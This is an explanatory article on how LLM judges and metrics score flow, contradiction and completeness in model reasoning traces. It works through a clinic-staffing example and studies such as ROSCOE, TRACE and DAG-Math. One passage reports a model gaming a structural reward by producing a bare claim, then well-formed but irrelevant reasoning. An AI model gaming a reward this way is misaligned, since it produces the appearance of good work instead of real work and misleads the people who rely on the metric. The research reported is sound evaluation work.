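# Automated coherence scoring of model-generated reasoning: what flow, contradiction and completeness metrics measure

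## What a coherence score is and how a language model produces one

A coherence score is a number meant to measure how well a piece of written reasoning holds together. The reasoning consists of the steps a language model writes out before it answers a problem, which researchers call a reasoning trace. A second language model, the LLM judge, usually produces the score after receiving the trace and a prompt asking for a grade. The prompt includes a rubric, which states the criteria and describes each grade.

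People score a model's reasoning because a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps before it are sound. A model can reach the right number by guessing, or by making two mistakes that cancel out. In their survey of scoring methods, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) describe how people use the scores to pick the best of several candidate solutions, reward a model during training, or guide a search through possible next steps. They also complain that the field has no settled vocabulary, so a word such as "coherence" covers different criteria in different papers.

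Some researchers grade several properties separately, usually logical flow (how well each step connects to the steps before it and is prepared by them), contradiction (two or more statements that cannot all be true) and completeness (whether the trace contains everything its conclusion needs, by some stated standard). Each grade is a sub-score, and a single number computed from several sub-scores is a composite index.

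Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026) use a single number for coherence in *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to skip some of its internal layers, hoping it would do more of its reasoning in readable text, and they needed to check that the text stayed coherent. The main text plots the coherence of the answers as one curve, with each point based on 60 prompts. The curve stays level through training, slightly below the unmodified model. The main text does not define coherence, so a reader cannot tell whether the level curve means that the steps still connect, that nothing is missing, or only that the sentences still read well.

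### From a trace to a number

Take a small planning problem. A clinic has three nurses on duty, each nurse can see 14 patients, and 50 patients have bookings. How many patients need cover from elsewhere? A model might write:

1. Three nurses are on duty, and each can see 14 patients.
2. 3 × 14 = 42, so the clinic can see 42 patients.
3. Fifty patients have bookings.
4. 50 − 42 = 8.
5. The clinic needs cover for 8 patients.

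Lee and Hockenmaier call the question the query and the five lines the trace, the last line of which contains the answer. Some methods grade the whole trace, while others first split it into steps at sentence ends, at blank lines, or wherever another model places a boundary. The choice of split matters because models format their reasoning differently, and the same argument can yield four steps when one model writes it and nine when another does.

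The researcher then puts the trace into the judge's prompt and decides what else to include. The coherence prompt in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) contains only the response, without the question that produced it, so a judge given this prompt couldn't check how many nurses the clinic has. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of judges that favour their own output, supplies the task as well. *Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which concerns physics problems, also supplies the correct final answer and a list of the key links that a solution must contain.

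The prompt sets the form of the judge's reply. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) asks for a short explanation followed by one number from 1 to 5 in square brackets. *Play Favorites* also asks for an explanation first, but follows it with one of five verbal verdicts, from "not at all" to "yes", which must be converted to numbers before averaging. Other prompts allow only a number.

Even a bare number has more behind it than the digit on the page. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and so a probability for each grade. The common practice is to keep the grade the model outputs. The alternative is to take the expected value,

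S = Σ s · p(s),

where s runs over the possible grades and p(s) is the judge's probability for each. In an example that Wang and colleagues print, where the judge grades the general quality of a travel blog post, grade 3 has probability 0.62 and grade 4 has 0.38. The most likely grade is 3; the expected value is about 3.38. A second post with 0.99 on grade 3 would also get a 3 by the first method, though the judge's assessment of the two clearly differs. Wang and colleagues prove the general point: distributions with different uncertainty can share a most likely grade and still differ in expected value. They also let the judge grade on a finer scale, such as 100 points, before converting back to 5.

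In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) use a version of this with GPT-4o-mini as judge, prompting it for an integer from 0 to 100. OpenAI's API returns only the 20 most likely tokens, so they average over the integers among those 20.

A judge model sometimes replies without a readable score. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) follows an earlier convention and assigns these replies the lowest grade. Roughly 98% of replies were invalid when the judge was Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, while the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family had no such failures. Under this convention, a low average can result from the judge's failure to follow the format rather than from the quality of the text.

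The last step is to average over traces. On a 10-point scale, one trace that falls from 9 to 1 lowers the mean of 60 traces by 8/60, or about 0.13, the same as eight traces that each lose one point. Oozeer and colleagues avoid this problem by not averaging across outputs. They were looking for the strongest intervention on a model's internal activations that left its writing intact. At each strength, they sampled 20 outputs and rejected the strength if more than one scored below a threshold, which they set somewhere between 30 and 60. This rule detects two ruined outputs among eighteen good ones, which a mean would have hidden.

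Researchers check judge scores against human grades, or against another judge, with a handful of statistics:

- Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1.
- Spearman correlation does the same for the rank order of the scores, so the spacing between grades drops out.
- Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters choose the same category, corrected for chance: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e the share that chance would produce.
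- Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − D_o / D_e, compares observed disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce, for any number of raters, with missing grades allowed and near misses counted as smaller errors where the scale has an order.

A judge can correlate perfectly with a human without ever giving the same grade. If it always grades one point lower, its Pearson correlation with the human is 1, but its kappa is zero or less. Ordinary correlations are lower. Fujinuma compared judge scores for the coherence of news summaries with human grades on a 1–5 scale. Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.47 on both Pearson and Spearman correlation, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.34 (Pearson) and 0.31 (Spearman). Both judges are far weaker than the models of late 2026.

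### Five versions of the clinic trace

The trace above, which is sound, is version A. Each of the other versions carries one defect.

- **B** leaves out line 2. The number 42 turns up in the subtraction with no origin, and the answer is still 8.
- **C** miscalculates 3 × 14 as 46 and carries the error through: 50 − 46 = 4, so the clinic needs cover for 4.
- **D** is version A with an extra line after line 3, "The clinic can see all the booked patients." It then goes on to ask for cover for 8.
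- **E** starts from four nurses. 4 × 14 = 56, and 56 places are enough for 50 patients, so the clinic needs no cover.

Version E flows, doesn't contradict itself and has no missing steps, but it is wrong because the question gave three nurses. A manager who acted on it would have eight patients in the waiting room and nobody to see them.

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria for judging traces under four headings, which distinguish the four defects. Groundedness is whether a step is true to the information in the query, and E fails it at the first line. Validity is whether a step is free of errors of inference or calculation. C fails it at the multiplication, and D fails it at the inserted line, which conflicts with the capacity of 42 calculated just before. Coherence is whether earlier steps supply what a step needs, and B fails it. Utility is whether a step helps towards the correct answer,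 and the crucial steps of C and E fail it.

Papers blur Lee and Hockenmaier's distinction between validity and coherence more often than any of their others. A step is valid if it follows from what the question gives and what the trace has already established. In version B, "50 − 42 = 8" is valid because 42 can be derived from the question, but it is not coherent because the trace never derives it. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a step that reads "Next, we add 42 to 16" when nothing earlier explains the 42. They note that many authors treat coherence as a subtype of validity because both criteria depend on earlier steps. But version C needs a correction and version B needs an extra line, and a grade that combines the two criteria doesn't show which repair to make.

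The boundary of coherence in this sense is unclear, as Lee and Hockenmaier admit, because people disagree about how much a writer must spell out. Of two groups of annotators working with the same collection of science explanations, one marked the statement "A part of something is present in that something" as necessary to a chain of reasoning and the other did not. Many readers would multiply 3 by 14 themselves without noticing that version B had skipped that step, and they would not be misreading the trace.

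### What "coherence" means in judge prompts

Few judges receive anything like that definition. The oldest wording in current prompts comes from research on summarisation. The Document Understanding Conferences, which evaluated automatic summarisers in the 2000s, used a quality question on structure and coherence. It said that a good summary should be well organised and should build, sentence by sentence, into a coherent body of information about its topic. Researchers reused the wording to grade summaries in SummEval, a 2021 collection with human scores, and then in G-Eval, a 2023 method that used GPT-4 as the judge. In the version of the G-Eval prompt that Fujinuma reprints, the coherence criterion also requires the judge to check that the summary covers the article's main topic and key points. Coverage is a kind of completeness, so the prompt combined two properties before anyone applied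 it to reasoning.

*Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) adapts the summarisation form to grade rationales, which are short written justifications for the marks that a model gives to student essays. The prompt keeps the form's layout but adds logical demands, so missing steps, jumps from point to point and statements that contradict each other all lower the same 1–5 score. Versions B and D of the clinic trace could therefore both receive a 3.

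Many coherence prompts focus on organisation and readability. The prompt of Wang and colleagues lists logical flow, clear structure, consistent argumentation, well-ordered ideas and overall readability. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* defines its 0–5 scale by structure, clear progression and natural flow from sentence to sentence. Version D should lose marks for inconsistency under the first prompt, and perhaps under the second. Version B might lose a little on flow. Versions C and E are as tidy as A, and neither prompt gives a reason to mark them down.

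Oozeer and colleagues use a less demanding scale, which is reasonable for their purpose of detecting when an intervention has broken a model. A score of 0 means the text is not even valid English, 50 means it rambles, and 100 means it shows no signs of confusion. The prompt rules out any judgement of factual correctness and states that an incorrect answer can still score 100. It also asks for coherence "in the context of the question", although the printed template has a slot only for the generated text. The scale would do little to distinguish the clinic traces, since D might look confused but the rest would probably score near 100.

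*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) reports a prompt with almost word-for-word the same anchors, which was first used with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then found to be defective. The top anchor required an answer with "no hallucinations or other signs of confusion", but the closing note said that a completely incorrect answer could still score 100. Under this prompt, a judge could deny Version E the top score because its fourth nurse is a hallucination, or allow it because the nurse is only an error.

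Razdan and Balamurugan wrote a corrected rubric that limits coherence to intelligibility, connected ideas and a consistent train of thought, and rescored 960 responses with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Of these, 872 received the top mark. They changed the judge and the rubric together, so comparing these scores with the older ones cannot isolate the effect of the wording. Because about nine in ten responses received the same mark, the score can identify occasional failures but cannot rank the other responses.

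*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which researchers push a model towards particular values, and its coherence rubric gives the most weight to grammar and fluency. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, grades each turn from 0 to 100 on internal consistency, connection between sentences, grammar and natural language. Its prompt instructs it to ignore correctness and completeness and not to treat brevity as a flaw, and a single well-formed sentence can earn 85 or more. The scores do fall when the text breaks down. When the researchers raised the strength of one intervention on Llama-3.1-8B from 3 to 5, mean coherence fell from 90.3 to 11.6. A missing multiplication is a different kind of defect, and version B would count as a good short answer under this rubric.

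*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) comes closest to Lee and Hockenmaier. For the top coherence grade, a response must establish its premises before using them and connect its intermediate conclusions explicitly. Validity, completeness and efficiency each have a separate 1–5 scale, so version B loses marks for coherence and version C for validity. The scales still overlap. The lowest coherence grade covers reasoning that is "internally contradictory", and the lowest validity grade also mentions contradictions, so version D can lose marks on both scales for one sentence.

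Other definitions cover logic and exclude style. *Play Favorites* scores "logical robustness", which covers self-contradiction, gaps or errors in reasoning, and soundness given the premises, and it uses a separate prompt for correctness. In *R3* (2025), five of the authors graded 100 samples by hand on a three-point scale of logical coherence, judging "internal consistency, not factuality". The top grade requires no missing steps, contradictions or unjustified jumps, so a single grade combines all three components. Average grades ran from 2.6 to 2.9 out of 3. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) gives GPT-4o-mini much the same definition, with staying on topic added, but calls the property "faithfulness". That word is better kept for whether the written trace reflects the computation that produced the answer, which no judge can determine by checking the trace for contradictions.

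*MiraMind* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about mental health, uses a judge that assigns a coarse grade (coherent, partially coherent, incoherent) and also labels how each unit of reasoning relates to the context and to earlier units. The researchers compute rates of irrelevance and contradiction from these labels. The labels are more useful than a score such as 3 out of 5 because a reader can look up a marked line and dispute it. In version D, the judge would mark one line out of six.

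The table compares the main definitions with the four defective versions. The entries are based on each prompt's wording, not on runs with a judge.

| Definition given to the judge | B: step missing | C: wrong product | D: contradiction | E: wrong starting fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation and readability (Wang and colleagues) | perhaps | no | yes | no |
| No signs of confusion, correctness ignored (Oozeer and colleagues) | unlikely | no | perhaps | no |
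| Grammar, fluency, consistency (Liscio and colleagues) | unlikely | no | yes | no |
| Needed premises supplied by earlier steps (Lee and Hockenmaier) | yes | no | no | no |
| Premises before use, no contradiction (Jiang and colleagues) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Internal logic, given the premises (*Play Favorites*) | yes | yes | yes | unclear |
| Logic checked against a reference solution (*Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning*) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

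The *Play Favorites* row is marked "unclear" because the result depends on which premises count. Four nurses is an error under the premises in the task, but the reasoning is sound under the premises the response adopts. Only the judge in the last row is certain to catch version E, because it is given the correct answer. Its score therefore no longer measures coherence alone.

### Five premises behind a composite index

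Different definitions of "coherence" would be harmless if every paper printed its rubric next to its results and readers kept to that rubric's narrow meaning. A composite index makes this harder because its total doesn't show the definitions behind it, and anyone who relies on the total accepts five premises.

1. *The judge applies the stated definition.* A prompt can order the judge to ignore correctness, but whether the grades then ignore it is an empirical matter. Where the prompt contradicts itself, as in the case that Razdan and Balamurugan corrected, there is no single definition to apply.

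2. *Each sub-score measures what it names.* The term for this is construct validity, and it has nothing to do with the validity of a step. Jiang and colleagues say plainly that their rubric still awaits a test of it. The gap between name and measure can be wide: Raza, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *HumaniBench*, a benchmark for models that handle images and text, measure "reasoning" by coherence and relevance to the context, while cautioning that such metrics capture only part of each principle. Version E is coherent and on topic.

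3. *The sub-scores are distinct.* Overlapping wording, like the two scales that both punish a contradiction, already breaks this on paper. Raters can break it even where the wording is clean, through the halo effect, in which an overall impression pulls the grades on separate criteria together.

4. *The weights have a justification.* Every total fixes how much completeness a gain in flow can buy, whether or not anyone chose the rate. The physics rubric tells the judge to "jointly consider" three criteria and return a single grade from 1 to 10. That leaves the weighting to the judge, where nobody can inspect it.

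5. *The total tracks informed human judgement.* Razdan and Balamurugan had no human grades to compare with either of their judges. Fujinuma had them, and found the moderate correlations given above, but for summaries of news articles. The people whose judgement matters for a reasoning trace are those who know the subject well enough to notice the fourth nurse.

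## Logical flow: whether each step connects to the steps before it

Researchers use "flow" for at least four properties of a reasoning trace, and a trace can have some of them without the others.

- *Smooth wording*: the sentences read easily one after another.
- *Sensible order*: the steps come in a sequence that a reader can follow.
- *Prerequisites stated before use*: every fact or number that a step relies on appears earlier, in the question or in the trace. This is coherence in the sense of Lee and Hockenmaier.
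- *Entailment*: if the question's information and the earlier steps are true, the step must be true. This is the strict form of the validity of a step.

The sound clinic trace (A), the one without the multiplication (B) and the one with the wrong product (C) fare as follows.

| Sense of flow | A: sound | B: step missing | C: wrong product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth wording | passes | passes | passes |
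| Sensible order | passes | passes | passes |
| Prerequisites stated before use | passes | fails at "50 − 42 = 8" | passes |
| Entailment | passes | passes | fails at "3 × 14 = 46" |

Metrics based on wording and order can't distinguish the three traces. The lines that remain in version B are still in the right order, and "46" in version C reads as easily as "42". Version C fails the entailment test only once, because "50 − 46 = 4" follows from the lines above it. A score based on the number of broken links would count one bad step out of five, even though the error carries through to the answer.

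The order of steps and their prerequisites are easy to confuse. Lee and Hockenmaier describe making incoherent traces for testing by shuffling coherent ones, a simple method that disrupts both. But a trace that alternates between two sub-problems line by line can state every prerequisite before it is needed and still be hard to follow.

Whether a step is entailed depends on what counts as a premise. In version A, "Fifty patients have bookings" follows from the question, not from the multiplication above it. A program that tests each line only against the one before it would therefore give a sound trace a lower score.

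### Entailment models on pairs of steps

Before LLM judges became common, researchers built flow scores from natural language inference models. These small classifiers estimate the probability that one piece of text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the best-known example, proposed 18 scores in four families. Two families compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to check whether the steps stay close to the problem and avoid repetition. The other two, "logical inference" and "language coherence", relate to flow.

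The logical inference family includes a score for the trace's agreement with itself:

1 − max p_contr(hᵢ, hⱼ), over all pairs of steps with j < i,

where p_contr is the classifier's probability that two steps contradict each other. The maximum means that a single likely contradiction anywhere lowers the score for the whole trace. Despite the family's name, the formula does not use the probability of entailment. It tests a weaker property that some authors also call validity, namely that a step doesn't conflict with earlier ones. Version B has no conflicting pair and should score well. Version C would lose marks only if the classifier could multiply.

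Language coherence measures how smooth the wording is. It combines a grammar classifier with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely each token is under a language model (here GPT-2 Large). An unexplained 42 may raise perplexity a little, but an unusual surname can too, so high perplexity need not indicate a gap in the reasoning.

Golovneva and colleagues compared the scores with error labels from five expert annotators, using Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Across five datasets, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.58 for the logical inference family and from −0.21 to 0.52 for language coherence. These figures overstate typical agreement, since each is the best result over all the error types in its dataset. The scores also shifted between datasets. For one score, a threshold that separated clean from damaged traces in one dataset would have flagged nearly every clean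 trace in another.

Results were much weaker in a later test. Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, had five models write reasoning about 8,600 factual claims, mostly political, and then degraded the traces by varying amounts. ROSCOE's logical inference family correlated with the amount of damage at only 0.01 to 0.05, depending on the model that wrote the traces, and the correlation for language coherence was within 0.03 of zero. An LLM judge with a 2024 design correlated at 0.03 to 0.04.

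Nandi and colleagues report 0.24 to 0.29 for their own score, MarODE. Most of that comes from a coherence term, which simulates random walks over the steps, using probabilities computed from the embeddings, and records the share of moves that land on a neighbouring step. This term comes closest to measuring whether the steps are in a sensible order, but it does so loosely, because a move one step back counts as much as a move one step forward. Nandi and colleagues also designed the damage used in this test, which gave their score an advantage. Against human judgements of grade-school mathematics, where it had no such advantage, the full score reached 0.19 and the coherence term alone 0.18.

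### Labelling each step's role

Another approach classifies each step by its role in the argument, regardless of what it asserts. In *TRACE*, Kim and Yang (2026) split a trace into sentences and use a small trained classifier to give each sentence any of eight labels. Six come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument: claim, data, warrant (the reason that links data to claim), backing (support for the warrant, such as a theorem), qualifier (an expression of certainty or doubt) and rebuttal. The other two, monitoring and evaluation, come from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people supervise their own thinking.

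The score has two components:

TRACE = 0.7 · V + 0.3 · C

V, called state validity, measures how closely each sentence's labels match a combination the researchers allow, such as a claim alone or data with a warrant. For each sentence, the program finds the closest allowed combination, then divides the number of labels the sentence shares with it by the number of distinct labels in the two combined. A claim alone gets 1, a claim with a qualifier gets 0.5, and monitoring alone gets 0. V is the average of these scores over all sentences. It has little to do with the validity of a step as defined above.

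C, called transition coherence, is the part that concerns flow. The eight labels form an 8 × 8 matrix of possible moves from one sentence to the next, and the researchers mark some cells as good and others as bad. Good moves include data to claim, warrant to claim, and monitoring to data. Bad moves include monitoring to monitoring and monitoring to qualifier, which they interpret as hesitation that goes nowhere. The remaining cells are neutral. Then

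C = ½ · ((N_good − N_bad) / N_total + 1),

so a trace with only good moves gets 1 and a trace with as many bad moves as good ones gets 0.5.

Versions A and C of the clinic trace differ only in their digits. Their sentences have the same roles, so TRACE should give them the same score. Version B omits one sentence, but the remaining sentences keep their roles. TRACE therefore measures a fifth property, argumentative form, which overlaps with sensible order. It does not check prerequisites or entailment.

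The classifier was trained on about 100,000 sentences labelled by GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Its average F1 was 0.67 against labels that three researchers assigned by hand to 400 sentences. (F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true labels found; 1 is perfect.) It scored lowest, 0.55, on warrants, the label for inferential links.

#### The correlation with accuracy

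Kim and Yang collected 26,320 traces on 39 benchmarks from seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, all from 2025. Across the 273 pairs of model and benchmark, the mean TRACE score had a correlation of 0.741 with the share of correct answers. The correlations for token count, perplexity and lexical diversity were all between −0.21 and 0.22.

The 0.741 correlation is real but easy to overinterpret. The researchers chose the good and bad moves by trying the possible sets and keeping the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy, so the result partly reflects that search. Each point is also an average over as many as 100 questions. Easy benchmarks produce both confident, orderly reasoning and correct answers, which alone would create a strong correlation even if the score could not be used to identify wrong answers within a benchmark.

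The link between score and correctness is weaker in comparisons closer to the level of a single trace. Within the six subject areas, correct answers scored 0.038 to 0.071 higher than incorrect ones on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, all seven models answered between 95% and 99% correctly, yet their mean scores ranged from 0.591 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.751 for gpt-oss-120b. The score difference between those two models, which reflects style, was more than twice the largest average gap between correct and incorrect answers.

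Kim and Yang give an example of a trace that scored high but reached the wrong answer. The question was whether oxygen reacts faster or slower in acidic solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet argued that acids supply protons and protons speed up the reaction, so the reaction is faster. The correct answer is slower. The trace still scored 0.86. Its backing led to claims, as it should, and it got credit for more good moves when the model "double-checked" itself and repeated the false premise.

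Their example of the opposite error is a psychiatric diagnosis that gpt-oss-20b got right, although its reasoning scored 0.42. They read the low score as a sign of brittle reasoning, which seems too harsh. The model considered two other diagnoses and ruled each out for a stated reason, one because the patient had no acute stressor and the other because the symptoms had lasted only six weeks. A doctor would do the same, but TRACE counts rebuttals and qualifiers as structural weakness.

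A model can also learn the form without the substance. When the researchers used the TRACE score as the only training reward, the model's reasoning shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. After they added a reward for length, it wrote well-structured reasoning that was irrelevant to the problem. (The broader effect of reinforcement learning on coherence belongs with the comparison of coherence and correct answers.)

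### Graph-based scores

The steps in a trace usually form a network rather than a line. In version A, the subtraction uses both the result of the multiplication and the number of bookings, which don't depend on each other. Graph-based scores represent each step as a node, with an arrow to each step that uses it.

In *DAG-Math*, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to write its solution in this form, with each step giving its justification, the numbers of the steps it depends on, and its conclusion. They call a trace logically closed if every step except the last is used by at least one later step. The perfect reasoning rate is the share of traces that are both logically closed and correct.

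A toy example shows how this rate can differ from accuracy. Suppose two chains of L steps start from the same point, one leading to the right answer and the other to a wrong one, and the model picks at random among the next available steps on either chain. It reaches the right answer half the time. It leaves no stray steps only if it stays on one chain throughout, so the perfect reasoning rate is (1/2)^(L−1), or about 3% for six steps.

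With real models the difference is smaller but still large. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 52.4% of questions correctly without extended thinking, and its perfect reasoning rate was 17.0%. With extended thinking, the figures were 64.0% and 35.9%. Roughly a third of the correct solutions were therefore logically closed without extended thinking, and just over half with it. Zhang and colleagues also had other models extract the graphs and found that overall closure scores hardly changed, so the result doesn't seem to depend on which model extracts them.

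The meaning of an unused step is less clear. They treat it as evidence that the model was searching among possibilities. But most readers would welcome some unused steps as checks. For example, if the clinic trace included the line "42 is fewer than 50, so some patients will need cover", the trace would fail because no later step would use that line.

Closure also differs from the four senses of flow in that it tests whether later steps use a given step, while they test whether earlier steps support it. Version C is logically closed and fails only the comparison with the correct answer. The result for version B depends on whether the person or model drawing the graph connects the subtraction to the line about three nurses. If so, every line is used and the gap disappears.

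*Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) scores the two directions separately. It rates each step for validity (whether it follows from its premises), relevance (whether a later step uses its conclusion) and atomicity (whether it applies a single, minimal rule of inference). Atomicity is another way to detect version B, where one line covers both a multiplication and a subtraction.

Some graph scores with "coherence" in their name measure something else entirely. Revalor, Quer and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHEVAL*, sample several traces for the same question, turn each into a graph, and compute

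1 / (1 + mean distance between the graphs).

This score measures how much the traces agree with one another. If a model produced version C five times in the same words, the mean distance would be 0 and the score would be 1, the maximum. Revalor and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score high by repeating the same flawed reasoning.

### Judges, and the best case for a flow score

In the simplest and most common method, an LLM judge reads the full trace and grades it as a whole. *Filtered Reasoning Score* prompts the judge to analyse each step, but the judge returns only four scores from 1 to 5, one of them for coherence. The prompt also has a field for the reference answer, so the coherence score may not measure coherence alone.

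Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, instead have the judge grade one step at a time and show it only the question and the steps so far. They want to keep hindsight from affecting the grade, because a judge that has already seen version B arrive at 8 may excuse the unexplained 42.

To test the method, the researchers took 100 solutions to grade-school problems and 100 to harder competition problems, half of them flawed. Mathematics teachers labeled every step for relevance (whether it addresses a necessary part of the problem) and coherence (whether it follows logically from the steps before it). The researchers then measured how well each judge reproduced the coherence labels, using macro-F1, which weights the rare incoherent steps as heavily as the common coherent ones.

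On the grade-school problems, hiding the later steps raised the macro-F1 score of Phi-3.5-mini, a very small model, from 0.50 to 0.61. GPT-4o, a 2024 model and the strongest judge tested, went from 0.76 to 0.77, and on the harder problems it stayed at 0.70. Hiding later steps to prevent hindsight therefore matters mainly for weak judges, at least for judging coherence, and may not matter at all for the judges of late 2026. Macro-F1 is more informative here than plain accuracy. Phi-3.5-mini agreed with the teachers on 84% of steps when it saw the whole trace, but a judge can do about that well by calling nearly every step coherent.

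Unlike a holistic grade, step-level grading locates the jumps that would confuse a reader, which is the best reason to score flow. In version B, a good judge flags the step "50 − 42 = 8". This is useful even when the answer is right, because a manager who wants to check the 8 needs to know where the 42 came from. C2-Faith, a benchmark covered under completeness, tests judges on steps that researchers have deliberately broken.

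Such jumps may also affect the answer. Do and colleagues found that, among the flawed grade-school solutions, 52% of those whose steps were all relevant and coherent still reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the rest. People assigned the labels, so the result concerns flow itself rather than an automated judge's estimate of it. But it is based on about 50 solutions and combines coherence with relevance. Do and colleagues also found that telling two reasoning models to attend to both properties at every step raised accuracy on AIME problems by an average of 1.1 points.

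### When every link holds and the answer still doesn't follow

Suppose a judge correctly confirms that each step is strictly entailed by the question's information and the steps before it. If that information is true, every step is true, including the last. The judge still hasn't checked whether the chain addresses the question or whether it leads to the answer the model submits.

*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, which was asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. In its trace, the model identified both directors, gave their birth years as 1960 and 1926, and concluded that the director of *Moonstruck* was born earlier. It then answered *Please Give*. Every step in the trace is true and supported, so a check confined to the steps would find no fault.

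Their definitions separate the two levels:

- A trace is *locally sound* if every substantive step has the support of the supplied evidence and the preceding steps. One unsupported step is enough to fail the trace.
- A response is *globally sufficient* if it meets two conditions. The trace must pursue what the question asks (alignment), and its statements, taken as premises, must establish the submitted answer (closure, which has nothing to do with Zhang's logically closed graphs).

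The local-global gap is the set of responses whose individual steps are sound but together don't solve the problem. In the clinic problem, if a model correctly computed 42 but submitted it as the number of patients needing cover, its response would be in this gap.

To find out how often this happens, Chu and colleagues sampled 1,300 questions from three benchmarks that require combining facts from several passages. They kept the 866 for which the supplied evidence supported exactly one answer, to avoid blaming a model for a defective question. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B each answered all 866, giving 2,598 responses. Two people independently labelled each response without knowing which model wrote it, and another person settled disagreements. Before that stage, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the soundness of steps, 0.74 for alignment and 0.80 for closure, which is good agreement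 for such judgements.

Of the 2,598 responses, 79.3% were locally sound, 88.0% were globally sufficient and 73.7% were both. Another 145 were locally sound but globally insufficient. These were 7.0% of the locally sound responses, so a trace whose steps are all locally sound usually establishes its answer. But they were also 46.3% of all globally insufficient responses, and 132 of them gave a wrong answer, accounting for more than a quarter of the wrong answers in the sample.

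In 69 of the 145, the trace established the correct answer but the model submitted a different one, as with *Moonstruck*. In 51 the trace worked toward the wrong target, and in 25 it ended too early. The opposite mismatch was more common. In 371 responses, the trace led properly to its answer but relied on an unsupported step, as in version C and version E (the one with four nurses).

Tools that compare claims with evidence miss most responses in the gap. Chu and colleagues tested three of them (RAGAS, VeriScore and AlignScore, from 2023 and 2024), with thresholds set to flag no more than 5% of reliable traces. The best tool caught 11.0% of the responses in the gap and 40.8% of the locally unsound ones. Two judges with narrower tasks did better. One checked only whether the trace pursued the question's target, and caught 66.7% of the wrong-target cases. The other checked only whether the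 trace established the submitted answer, and caught 56.5% of the cases in which the model switched answers. Each was poor at the other's task, so an evaluator would need both, as well as a check of the steps.

Training can improve the steps and still widen the gap. The researchers fine-tuned the same three models on well-supported solutions and used GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, to grade the results. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the share of responses in the gap rose from 5.4% to more than 10%. The trade-off was clearest on MuSiQue, the hardest benchmark, where fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's share of locally sound traces from 43.1% to 81.3%. A developer who tracked only the links between steps would have recorded a large improvement, but the share of globally sufficient responses fell from 71.8% to 62.5%.

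## Contradiction: whether the steps can all be true together

Contradiction is an appealing measure because a judge can often detect it without the correct answer or much knowledge of the subject. For example, Qwen3-8B concluded in its reasoning that the answer was *Moonstruck*, then submitted *Please Give*. If the submitted answer counts as one of the model's statements, this is a contradiction, and a reader can see it without knowing when either film's director was born.

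A trace can be free of contradiction and still be wrong. In version E of the clinic trace, for example, the figure of four nurses conflicts only with the question. Version D contradicts itself regardless of the question, because it contains both a statement that the clinic can see all the booked patients and a later request for cover for 8. A judge that treats the question's facts as part of the trace will report a contradiction in both versions, while a judge given only the trace can report one only in D.

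The contradiction score is more useful if it counts "3 × 14 = 46" in Version C only when another line implies a different product. In strict logic, any set of statements that includes this equation is inconsistent, because the equation cannot be true. But if every arithmetic error counted, the contradiction score would duplicate a check on the validity of steps.

Some questions contain contradictory conditions. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem that asks for the maximum of ab²c³d⁴, where a, b, c and d are positive numbers adding up to 10, then adds the condition that a = 10 and b = c = d = 0. Gemini-1.5-Flash, a 2024 model, ignored the added condition and gave an answer above 27,000. The benchmark's correct answer is 0, but zero is not positive, so that answer conflicts with the first condition. A judge that counted every conflict with the question would have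 to fail both answers.

In a rubric, "inconsistent" is broader than "contradictory". *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025), a benchmark of political statements, treats inconsistency as a scale with contradiction at the strong end, so two statements can be inconsistent even if both could be true. For example, "Staffing is comfortable today" and "the clinic needs cover for 8 patients" are in tension, but both could be true. A rubric that mentions only consistency leaves the judge to decide whether to flag such a pair.

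### Checking statements two at a time

The obvious way to look for contradictions is to compare every pair of statements, as ROSCOE does with its entailment model. A trace of n statements has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 statements give 10 pairs and 40 give 780. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pairs, a perfectly consistent trace of 40 statements will produce about 8 false contradictions on average. If errors were independent, only about one such trace in 2,500 would have no false alarms, and keeping the chance of a false alarm below 5% would require an error rate of about one pair in 15,000. Real errors cluster around ambiguous sentences, so more traces would avoid false alarms than this estimate suggests, but the risk still grows with the number of statements. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) raises this objection to pairwise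 checks.

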